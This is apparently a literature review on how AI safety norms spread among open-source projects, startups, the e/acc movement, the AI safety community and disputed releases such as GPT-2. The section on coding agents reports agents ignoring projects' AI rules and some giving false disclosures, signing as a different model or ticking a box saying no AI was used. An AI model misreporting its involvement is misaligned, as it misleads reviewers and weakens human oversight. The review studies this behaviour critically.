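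The policy also forbids using AI to fix problems labelled "good first issue", which are easy, non-urgent tasks that the project keeps for newcomers to learn on. This reasoning is consistent with Lave and Wenger's account of learning. A newcomer who passes a reviewer's comments to a language model gets the code accepted without learning what the reviewer was worried about, so a few years later the project has too few reviewers.

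Members argued mainly about reviewers' workload. Savva found that accountability and the protection of reviewers were the most common themes, with 26 occurrences each, followed by revisions to the policy, contributors' understanding of their own code and the disclosure of AI use. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions (#154441)* likewise gives a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025 as the reason for the policy. Human review may well catch dangerous mistakes, but if that is a by-product, the rule could be fragile. Once AI tools write code that rarely annoys reviewers, or do the reviewing themselves, the complaint behind the rule will fade, even if the code still has rare serious flaws.

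The first dispute over the policy came soon. Somebody pointed out that a change had gone into LLVM without disclosing that AI had helped write it, and complained that the project's own maintainers were not following the policy. Others answered that nobody had broken it. Participants also found the wording on disclosure unclear. The norm is at an early stage, with some people ready to scold violators before the group has agreed on what counts as a violation. How maintainers settle such cases will probably matter more to newcomers than the policy's wording.

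Savva read what people chose to post, which suits a study of how people put a norm into words. The threads leave out members who disagreed silently or never noticed the debate, and they can't show how many contributors now review their code before submitting it.

### What other projects have written down

LLVM is one of many projects that have recently adopted such rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found that 245, about one in eight, had rules on AI for contributors. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations and classified all 281 by hand. Of these, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9 per cent forbid it.

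The conditions these policies place on AI use matter more for safety than the permission to use it. Of the policies, 67.3 per cent require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, reviewing and testing the code. Contributors must disclose their use of AI under 48.8 per cent, and 43.4 per cent make them explicitly responsible for what they submit. But fewer than a third cover issues, bug reports or security reports. This is a serious gap, because maintainers who have to sift through invented security flaws have less time for real ones. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws to remove the incentive to make them up.

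Yang and colleagues studied 67 prominent projects and sorted them by the reasoning behind their rules on AI-assisted work. Forty accept such work under special conditions, such as disclosure or a human who takes responsibility for it. Fourteen reject it in principle, often because it is unclear who owns the copyright. The other 13 apply their usual quality standards, largely regardless of the tools used. Two people who labeled the projects independently usually agreed, but they had the most trouble telling the first group from the third.

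Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you... An Empirical Framework of AI Contribution Policies*, offer a good explanation for why projects with unwritten standards suddenly want written ones. Preparing a contribution used to take so much work that submitting one was evidence of commitment. Even a weak first attempt was worth a reviewer's time, because its author might become a regular. AI has made that evidence easy to fake. Robles and German chose the 209 projects they examined for variety, so their study shows the range of reasons better than it shows how common each one is.

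Developers broadly agree that a person should answer for code that AI helped to write, but they have no shared custom for disclosing that help. The Apache Kafka project asks contributors to credit AI tools in a line at the end of the commit message, the note that accompanies each change. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any line that names an AI tool as co-author. A newcomer to several of these projects could therefore easily break a rule while trying to be honest about using AI.

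Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories and found that explicit credit to AI rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40 per cent by late 2025. Commits with such credit drew 23 per cent more questions, but no more hostility. These results suggest that a disclosure norm is taking hold, but the 40 per cent is not the share of AI users who disclose, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and so missed developers who used AI without saying so.

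Part of the rise may reflect vendors' default settings that developers never changed, rather than a norm. Hora and colleagues point out that some coding agents add themselves as co-authors by default. Explicit credit appeared in 80.5 per cent of the commits that mentioned Claude, but in only 9.0 per cent of those that mentioned Copilot.

Written policies are just as hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues caution that the documents they studied don't show whether projects enforce the rules, and Hora and colleagues cite a study from before the AI boom in which most projects departed from their own written process for contributions. The policies are at least specific about penalties. Among those that Hora and colleagues examined, 91 mention closing poor AI-generated submissions with little or no review, and 39 mention banning or blocking people. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list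 of people who have submitted bad AI-generated work and invites other projects to use it. Sanctions are weaker when contributors can easily leave for another project. A shared list could restore some of their force because a bad reputation would follow a contributor to the next project, though it could also follow somebody who had made one honest mistake.

Projects are still changing these rules quickly. Hora and colleagues traced 92 files devoted to AI policy and found that maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half. Frequent changes may be normal for this type of rule. In *From Collaboration to Regulation*, Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026) used 109 documents and more than 1,700 commits to trace the rules of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, three systems for building AI models. Working rules, such as how to submit code and what reviewers will accept, generally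 appeared earlier and changed more often than rules about who holds which role. The study covers rules in general at three large, company-backed projects, so it is only a rough guide to what a small volunteer project will do about AI.

### r/opensource bans AI projects

LLVM's members argued for well over a year before they had a policy. The moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, announced a ban on AI projects over a weekend in October 2026. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that the ban covers projects that use AI, projects made by AI and projects "intended for AI".

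The moderators added other conditions for presenting a project. It must be at least a year old and have an existing community and about three or more contributors, and the person posting must have a Reddit account at least a year old. Because the moderators couldn't distinguish AI-written from AI-translated text, they told people who don't write in English to find a different community. Anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception is permanently banned. The moderators estimated they were getting 20 such requests a day.

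Users objected at once. One had maintained a package alone for nine years, without AI, and could no longer post about it. More than a dozen asked whether the ban now covered Linux, since its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it. Another moderator publicly disagreed with the language rule and reported learning of the changes from notifications. Somebody asked how the moderators would tell a project written by AI from one that had only used AI to look for bugs. The moderator who announced the ban replied that there was no "objective" way to do it.

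The ban may well reduce the moderators' workload, but it does little for safety. r/opensource bars any project that AI helped to write, however carefully reviewed, so its developers gain nothing by reading the code and answering for it, as contributors to LLVM can do to comply with that project's policy. Read literally, the rule even bars tools for testing the safety of AI models, since they are "intended for AI". It also gives developers a reason to hide their use of AI, whereas a disclosure rule is meant to get them to reveal it.

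It's too early to call the ban a norm. Moderators can remove the banned posts whatever members think, so a forum without them isn't evidence that anyone believes posting them is wrong. The complaints don't measure opinion well either, because people shut out by a new rule have more reason to comment than people relieved by it.

### AI agents rarely look up the rules

All these policies assume that the contributor knows about them, which is doubtful when an agent does the work. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents real bugs to fix in 49 repositories that have rules about AI. The agents worked on private copies, and each had to prepare the code and a description of it as if for submission. In 347 runs without any hint about the rules, the agents opened the relevant policy file only 12 times (3.5 per cent).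 Of the 248 violations in these runs, 242 happened without the agent opening the file.

The researchers then quoted the rule in a file that the agent loads when it starts. Separately, they took unprompted runs that had broken a rule, told the agent which rule, and asked for a correction. The table gives the share of runs that complied, from the worst of the four agents to the best.

| What the rule requires | Unprompted | Rule quoted at the start | After a correction |
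|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | not measured | 0–33% |
| Contribute nothing written by AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Corrections worked well when the agent had to add something, such as a test or a disclosure, but mostly failed when it had to stop. Most bans on AI contributions had no effect, though GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in three of 30 runs when shown the ban, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in seven of 30 after a correction. Yang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they write in their summary that the agents never refused to contribute to projects that ban AI.

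Some disclosures were false. Agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek's model sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. A false disclosure is worse for a reviewer than none, because it gives her a reason to check the work less carefully.

In Bicchieri's terms, an agent usually fails the first condition for following a norm, which is knowing that the rule exists. But the experiment couldn't test whether agents learn norms over time, as a newcomer does from a maintainer's comments, because each run began with a fresh copy and no maintainer saw the result. The study also had no human comparison group, so we can't say that agents are worse than people, many of whom also skip the contributor guide.

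The numbers for leaving a step to a human are especially weak because each agent had only nine or ten valid runs. An agent with no successes in nine runs could still have a true success rate of up to a third. The researchers also suggest that more capable models are less likely to withdraw their work, but they base this partly on a comparison of none in 30 with two in 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Newer models may also behave differently.

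For now, a project that wants its ban followed has to enforce it outside the agent. Yang and colleagues suggest an automatic check that blocks the change, a required human review, or a program that closes submissions from AI. Some projects also put instructions in the files that agents load, which seems worth doing for disclosure and testing but not enough for a ban. Without such enforcement, the rule depends on the developer who started the agent. If she knows what the project expects, she can tell the agent to run the checks, and she can read its code herself and decide not to submit it. If neither she nor the agent has opened the policy file, the maintainer who receives the code may be the first person to think about the rule.

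## Studies of startups and the social circles around them

Unlike LLVM's members, who argued about AI on a public forum, engineers at a small company settle such questions in person or in a private chat. Researchers therefore have to rely on what founders and developers tell them. Most of their studies cover ethics or "responsible AI", meaning mainly biased results, privacy, opaque models and harm to users. They contain much less about the severe dangers that the large laboratories' frameworks cover.

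### "It is just a prototype"

For *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed eight people on three Finnish healthcare projects. The projects were a statistical tool to detect social marginalization, a speech-recognition tool to help with diagnosis, and an indoor navigation tool. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected developers there to think more about ethics than most. They call the projects "startup-like" because the teams were short of time and money and were building prototypes, although real customers were already testing the prototypes.

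None of the teams had discussed how its system might affect the people who used it or were assessed by it, though the developers could name possible harms when an interviewer asked. An analyst on the marginalization tool said it might change how a region distributed funds, or lead a school to do something useless, but that "no one is going to die because of it". The analyst also said that a prototype "doesn't really have any responsibility issues in it". A developer on the navigation tool said the team just gave it to users to test, with a note that it was still in development.

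These developers agreed that engineers should think about harm, but they thought this applied to finished products, and theirs wasn't finished. In Bicchieri's terms, they accepted the rule but denied that they were in the situation it covers. A rule that starts at launch has little force in a company that always regards its product as unfinished, and some early choices, such as how a system learns, are hard to undo later. A hobbyist can make the same excuse by labeling a model "experimental", even though strangers can still download it.

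Vakkuri and colleagues write of a "complete ignorance of ethical consideration", which overstates their own results. All three teams documented their code and tracked who had changed what, and developers worried about keeping personal data secure, though one admitted that their team hadn't paid much attention to it yet.

In an earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies, two of which had fewer than 25 employees. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organization, but all six answered "no" when asked whether their development practices took it into account. The researchers conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. But the interviewee they quote, who worked on medical AI at one of the small firms, said that clear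 regulations made the team think about ethics "even less". The rules may still have made the product safer, but they would help less with risks they didn't mention.

### What a small firm can afford

*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) is based on interviews with 17 people, most of them at startups, some of which had fewer than 15 employees. Nearly every organization worried about releasing a biased model, but no interviewee had an effective way to evaluate fairness.

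A startup that trained a model on videos of dogs risked an unpredictable drop in performance each time it retrained the model on new data. A richer company can train a model several times on the same data and keep the best result, but this one couldn't afford to. It therefore put off adding more varied data until its users clearly needed it. This kept the product stable, but in a released product the same policy could leave a model's blind spots in place for longer. The startup's engineers presumably wanted good records all along, but it could afford to save every version of its models and data only because Google had awarded it free cloud computing.

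Hopkins and Booth also heard views that money doesn't explain. Five interviewees thought it safe to release a model that might be biased, because a person could override it or stop using it. Hopkins and Booth object that people tend to defer to a model's predictions even when they would do better alone. An executive at a medical diagnostics startup called the blind spots in the company's model "low risk" because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, though the patient who had the procedure might disagree.

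### What founders think investors want

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage startups in the United States. Many valued careful science but said investors and customers couldn't recognize it or didn't care about it. Two had explained the scientific merits of their technology to investors, who dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

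One founder said that the company had to report accuracy of at least 90 per cent, because people saw a 9 and didn't ask what the number measured. If necessary, the company would count a result as correct when the right answer was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three, which would raise the reported accuracy without changing the model. Another founder had trained and tested on varied data so that the product would work for more people, and found that this made it look worse than its competitors.

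Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a careful startup's model is right in 95 per cent of typical cases and 80 per cent of unusual ones. If 60 per cent of its test cases are typical, the startup reports an accuracy of 89 per cent. A rival's model is right in 93 per cent of typical cases and only 60 per cent of unusual ones, but the rival tests only typical cases and reports 93 per cent. An investor who compares the two reported figures will pick the rival's model, even though it is less accurate on both typical and unusual cases.

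Six of the entrepreneurs were hesitant about venture capital, and several used crowdfunding to keep control of their companies. One had refused clients' requests and was looking for investors who would accept losing some sales for the sake of shared values. But another admitted that being able to turn down money was a luxury.

Winecoff and Watkins interviewed founders but not investors, so their study shows what founders believe investors reward. Founders also have a reason to blame others for their exaggerations. Hopkins and Booth interviewed two investors, and they cite one of those interviews, along with the diagnostics executive's, as evidence that teams use accuracy figures to appease investors. Founders' beliefs can shape their conduct even if those beliefs are mistaken. If investors privately cared about unusual cases but every founder assumed they didn't, companies would still report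 flattering accuracy figures.

*Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021) is more encouraging. It reports that 58 per cent of the startups that answered its survey had adopted a set of AI principles. Adopting principles takes little effort, so what firms gave up to follow them matters more. According to *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), some had dropped training data or turned down business. Startups with ethical policies were also more likely to seek expert advice and look for more diverse data.

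The respondents may not be typical. *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024), a later presentation by a co-author, reports responses from 376 of 4,593 firms, or 8 per cent, and 59 per cent of those responding had principles. Founders who are proud of their company's principles are probably more willing to fill in a survey about them. If the firms that didn't answer were half as likely to have principles, the share of all 4,593 firms with principles would be about 32 per cent. The answers also came mainly from founders and senior executives, and their engineers might have described the company differently.

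### Building on other people's models

Most small firms now start from a model that someone else trained. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies people who do this. The researchers interviewed 18 developers, surveyed another 86 practitioners, and compared the results with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. Eight of the interviewees worked at small companies or on open-source projects.

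Survey respondents said they cared about all eight concerns the researchers asked about. Problems in the data used to adapt a model had the highest average rating, 4.56 out of 5. The lowest-rated concern, irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a model for medical decisions it was never certified for, still averaged 4.21.

Their practices were less consistent. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees mentioned testing a model for safety, but for some this meant trying a few random questions. Only five mentioned reading about a model's ethical and reliability problems when preparing, and three mentioned examining its data. Eight relied on the company behind the model to have followed good safety practice. One mentioned writing disclaimers to avoid responsibility. In the survey, the least common practice was collecting users' feedback about safety, although users are often the first to see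 a failure.

Developers' worries also differed from the recorded incidents. Irresponsible use or over-reliance had the lowest importance score but featured in 30.9 per cent of the incidents. Reliability failures featured in 50.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues infer that developers pay too little attention to misuse. That may be true, but the database collects harms that the public can see, so it will include a self-driving car that runs a red light but may miss a company that trains a model on stolen medical records. The incidents also came from companies of all sizes, so they can't show that these developers worried about the wrong things for their own products.

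High ratings are also weak evidence of commitment, because few people will tell a researcher that leaking private data is unimportant. The interviews are better evidence because the researchers asked open questions, though developers who volunteer to discuss safety for an hour probably care about it more than most. Only 17 of the 667 Hugging Face users the researchers contacted scheduled an interview, and 13 turned up. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own network. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a broader survey of 414 people from 43 countries, also found that familiarity with ethical principles and ways of reducing risk varied with role and region.

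### Somebody else's part of the system

Relying on the company behind a model is an example of a wider habit of leaving others to deal with harm. Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that one person can work on without knowing the details of the rest. This makes complicated software possible, but Widder and Nafus (2022) argue in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that it also teaches developers to treat harm as a matter for whoever works on another part. They interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers, including seven open-source contributors. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

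One engineer had assembled translation demos from an open-source framework and existing models. He began his interview by apologizing that his simple project would be of little use to research on ethics. He said his team didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because it belonged to an open-source project. He thought the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias in translation. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he took to be facts.

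People who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared himself to someone who builds pipe-making machines that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users, but was glad that programme managers dealt with them because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The leaders of the face-swapping project reasoned similarly when they blamed the licence for their lack of control.

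The engineers have a point, because someone who writes a general library can't foresee every use of it. Having many people in the chain can even make a system safer, depending on what they expect of each other. If each of five people independently has a 60 per cent chance of checking for a particular harm, the chance that nobody checks is only 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other four and has a 10 per cent chance of checking, that chance rises to 59 per cent.

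Later work treats this as a legal problem as well as a matter of conscience for engineers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can redirect blame to another. Regulators do sometimes hold someone liable, as when the US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million after it transmitted AI-generated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for what an AI system does. The list cites Widder and Nafus and includes responsibility divided within a company and between companies.

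Widder and Nafus found that two concerns, reputation and sympathy for the end user, did cross the boundaries between modules. The translation engineer didn't think bias was his to fix, but it bothered him somewhat that his company's logo would be on the demo. Widder and Nafus suggest asking developers to take responsibility for their relations with the people they deal with, instead of giving each developer a checklist that assumes knowledge of the whole system. That seems practical for a startup that can phone its supplier and its customer, but it would be harder for a hobbyist who merges two models posted by strangers.

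### Money, deadlines and habit

Startup engineers usually explain a skipped precaution by a shortage of time or money, and they are often right. The free cloud computing changed what the pet-care startup did without changing anyone's values. One founder whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed would have sought approval from the US medical regulator as soon as possible if it had cost less. Another said her company had dropped AI products she thought could save lives, partly because approval was expensive and hard to get.

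But the Finnish healthcare teams still documented code, tracked changes and fixed errors despite their deadlines, while nobody planned for misuse. Deadlines explain why a team drops some work, but which work it drops depends partly on what its members consider competent work. Self-interest also matters, because poor records soon cause trouble for the developers themselves, whereas misuse mostly hurts other people and may come years later.

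Larger budgets don't seem to be enough either. Three of the five companies in the 2019 study by Vakkuri and colleagues were large, and one had more than 100,000 employees, but their developers also said that their practices took no account of ethics. This is weak evidence because the study included so few interviews. Research on privacy offers better evidence that values influence practice. Winecoff and Watkins found that founders tended to adopt privacy protections that fitted their own beliefs even before strict laws applied to them, but looked for ways round medical rules that they considered arbitrary. The researchers acknowledge that money could again be another explanation, since the medical rules took more money and expertise to follow.

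Asking developers directly doesn't settle whether a firm skips a precaution because it can't afford it or because it doesn't want it. Gao and colleagues' respondents rated a lack of staff 4.26 out of 5 on average as a challenge, and a lack of time and money 4.00. But they agreed with nearly every challenge on the list, and the list didn't include indifference. Kemell and Vakkuri point out that the cost of AI ethics to a software company remains unclear, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

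### Effective accelerationism

Engineers also get their idea of competent work from people outside their company, some of whom think the main danger is going too slowly. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that treats faster technological development as a duty. Two of its pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in 2022. It argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that are better at capturing energy, that intelligence helps them do it, and that people should therefore help the process along. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded a chip company.

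The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he opposes. A founder who accepts this argument has a moral as well as a financial reason to ship early, and may consider a colleague irresponsible for wanting another week of testing.

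The best argument for e/acc, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics, is that if AI leads to new medicines, people will die during any delay whom a faster release would have saved. Nobody will be able to identify them. Newspapers report deaths caused by dangerous products but rarely deaths that an unreleased product would have prevented, so the public and regulators may be too cautious. Supporters also fear that strict rules would leave a few companies and governments in control of powerful AI.

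Suppose, for illustration, that delaying AI by a year would lead to a million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 1 in 8,000. Whether someone should want the delay therefore depends on how much they think a year of safety work would reduce that chance. Nobody has measured this reduction, and it has little bearing on most startups' decisions, since testing a property-valuation tool for another week would neither prevent such a catastrophe nor delay AI that saves lives.

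Critics object that we can't infer what people ought to do from a tendency of physical systems. It's also unclear why anyone would have a duty to help acceleration along if it were inevitable. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the movement's enthusiasm for technology but argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and stands to gain from fewer restrictions, although that doesn't make his argument wrong.

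The public evidence about e/acc consists mostly of its members' essays and posts and of journalists' reports. It shows what supporters say, and that some founders and investors put the label in their profiles. It doesn't show that engineers test less after adopting the label. An engineer who was already impatient with testing could have adopted it because it made that impatience seem respectable.

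### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists largely of people who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace it to several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists, who give great weight to future generations. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

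They illustrate the usual path with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company to make them safer. In Lave and Wenger's terms, the student moves from the edge of a group towards its centre. Fellowships such as MATS also pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, and people pick up a craft's unwritten standards through this kind of joint work. Funding helped too, including large sums committed in 2022 by a fund associated with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The community survived the exchange's bankruptcy later that year.

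Software companies usually release a product, see what breaks and fix it. This works well unless a mistake can't be undone or leaves nobody to fix it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that most AI researchers would be pleased with a success rate of 99.9 per cent. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would get a thousand wrong, and even one could be too many if it were catastrophic. Aircraft designers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour of flight. Navaie offers the aviation figure as an analogy, not a target, because AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate one.

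Navaie, who is also a critic, ran a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals compatible with human values. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie coded it alone. New papers are also unlikely to meet this standard, since other researchers usually can't replicate a result until it has been published. Still, the findings suggest that a community that asks AI companies to accept outside scrutiny would benefit from more outside scrutiny of its own research.

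Other critics complain that the community is closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers built their own intellectual world, which let them escape academia's faults but perhaps lose some of academia's strengths. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on Ahmed and colleagues to describe a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Many AI ethics researchers say the community neglects harms that AI systems already cause. A member's essay, *now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, also questions the "pyramid scheme argument" that someone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact, since nobody would be left to do the research if everybody recruited.

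Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community spreads its ideas, but not how its members build software. People who share a belief in catastrophic risk may still be careless in their own work, and safety researchers disagree about running AI agents without restrictions. The community's approval also matters little to hobbyists who have never wanted it. The community probably has the most influence on people who hope to work for one of its organizations, and the least on those who see it as a lobby for regulation.

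### How norms might travel between these groups

People often say that ideas about safety spread through hiring, investors, shared houses, social media and accelerators, which give young companies some money and a few months of coaching, usually in return for shares. For most of these routes, there is evidence that people meet or that ideas circulate, but little evidence that anybody then works differently.

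The best fieldwork on meeting places concerns an earlier technology, internet-connected devices. *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* followed European developers of these devices through meetups, workshops and conferences between 2016 and 2018 to see how they reasoned about ethics in their daily work. Reporters have described houses in the San Francisco Bay Area where AI founders or safety researchers live together, but their stories can't show whether the residents changed each other's habits.

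| Route | What is documented | What is only asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Founders told Winecoff and Watkins that they presented their models differently to suit investors | Pressure from investors makes the products less safe |
| Hiring and career advice | Ahmed and colleagues describe how the safety community advises people on careers, and how its members work throughout the industry | These recruits make their colleagues more careful |
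| Accelerators | Garry Tan, who runs the accelerator Y Combinator, has used the e/acc label in his online profile | Founders leave accelerators more willing to take risks |
| Shared houses and meetups | Developers gather there, and fieldworkers have watched them discuss ethics at meetups | Housemates adopt each other's standards for testing |
| Social media | E/acc spread there, and Andreessen's manifesto names its founders among its "patron saints" | Posts change what engineers test or release |

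Even if housemates or colleagues tested their models equally carefully, that wouldn't show that one had influenced the other. People choose whom to live with and work for, and some founders told Winecoff and Watkins that they chose investors who shared their values. A cautious founder with a cautious investor may have been just as cautious before they met.

Accelerators offer a way to separate influence from choice, because many more founders apply than get in. Researchers could compare founders who narrowly won a place with founders who narrowly missed one, and check a year later how each group tested its products. The two groups should start out much alike, so a large difference would suggest that the programme changed its members. However, the programme's money and deadlines, rather than its culture, could have caused the change. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need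 to compare programmes that offer similar money on similar schedules but give founders different advice about risk.

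## Case reports of disputed model releases

Public disputes over model releases leave a better record than housemates' conversations about testing, which are seldom written down. The record includes who objected, how they tried to punish the person responsible, and whether that person gave way. The best-documented early dispute in AI concerned a language model that is tiny by today's standards.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

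In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters instead of the full model's 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

When OpenAI announced that it would withhold its full language model, many machine-learning researchers dismissed the announcement as hype and complained that nobody could check work they couldn't see, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. People in AI policy mostly welcomed it. An appeal titled "Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model" drew a reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which questioned the "almost-universal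 perception" that access to AI is good in itself. At that point, those who withheld a model were breaking a norm and faced ridicule for it.

Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish his version on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, using computers that Google lent to researchers free of charge. He also asked readers to talk him out of publishing. Staff at OpenAI spent an hour on a call with him, which he found friendly but unconvincing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, then persuaded him. Shlegeris argued that GPT-2 might be harmless, but somebody would one day build something dangerous, and by then engineers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's decisions to wait. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not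 release his model.

He changed his conduct even though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, which is what Bicchieri's theory would lead us to expect. But the norm he was following hardly existed yet, so he was trying to help establish it.

He gave up little by withholding the model. In *Addendum*, he acknowledged that his copy performed significantly worse than the original, and it was weaker than even the small version OpenAI had already published. He also left his code online, as *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* shows. A cynic could say that withholding a failed model got him more attention than releasing it would have. But the failure also gave him an excuse to publish, since a weak model could do little harm, and he admitted he had been tempted.

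Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had been master's students at Brown University, published their copy of GPT-2 that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. They argued that if two students with no experience of language models could do this, many others could too. They also reported that they had tried and failed several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions. Leahy, by contrast, had got an hour of OpenAI's time. We can't tell whether a conversation would have changed the pair's plans, but nobody seems to have tried to change them.

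They also argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying. That was a fair point, but detection never worked very well. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, according to the company's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human articles, about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written.

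Gokaslan and Cohen suffered no obvious penalty. OpenAI thanked them and Leahy in its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The vulnerability database AVID later listed their copy as proof that someone with bad intentions could have done the same.

Other groups imitated OpenAI for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted similar staged releases. The startup AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator about as big as the models already available. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size copy when it wrote the follow-up in August. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". By November other organizations had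 released larger models, so holding back the last version of GPT-2 protected nobody. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give the field one full example of the process.

A norm of restraint is harder to maintain than a norm of sharing, because anyone who has a model can make it public without the others' agreement. Suppose six groups can each build a model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding it back. The chance that all six do so is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Staged release has a similar weakness. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

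The episode also damaged the credibility of later warnings. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of that class for around $20. When surprisetalk (2026) posted an old article, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, to a programmers' forum, a commenter wanted to add it to a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments". People remember OpenAI's decision as a false alarm, although the company had described it as an experiment.

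### EleutherAI's case for release

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It sold access through a commercial interface and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3*. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a Discord chat server for people who wanted to build an open equivalent. Leahy had withheld a copy of GPT-2 a year earlier and was now helping to publish a more powerful model.

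Most of EleutherAI's early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, *EleutherAI*, 2022). Using donated computing, the group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, each the largest public English-language model of its type at the time.

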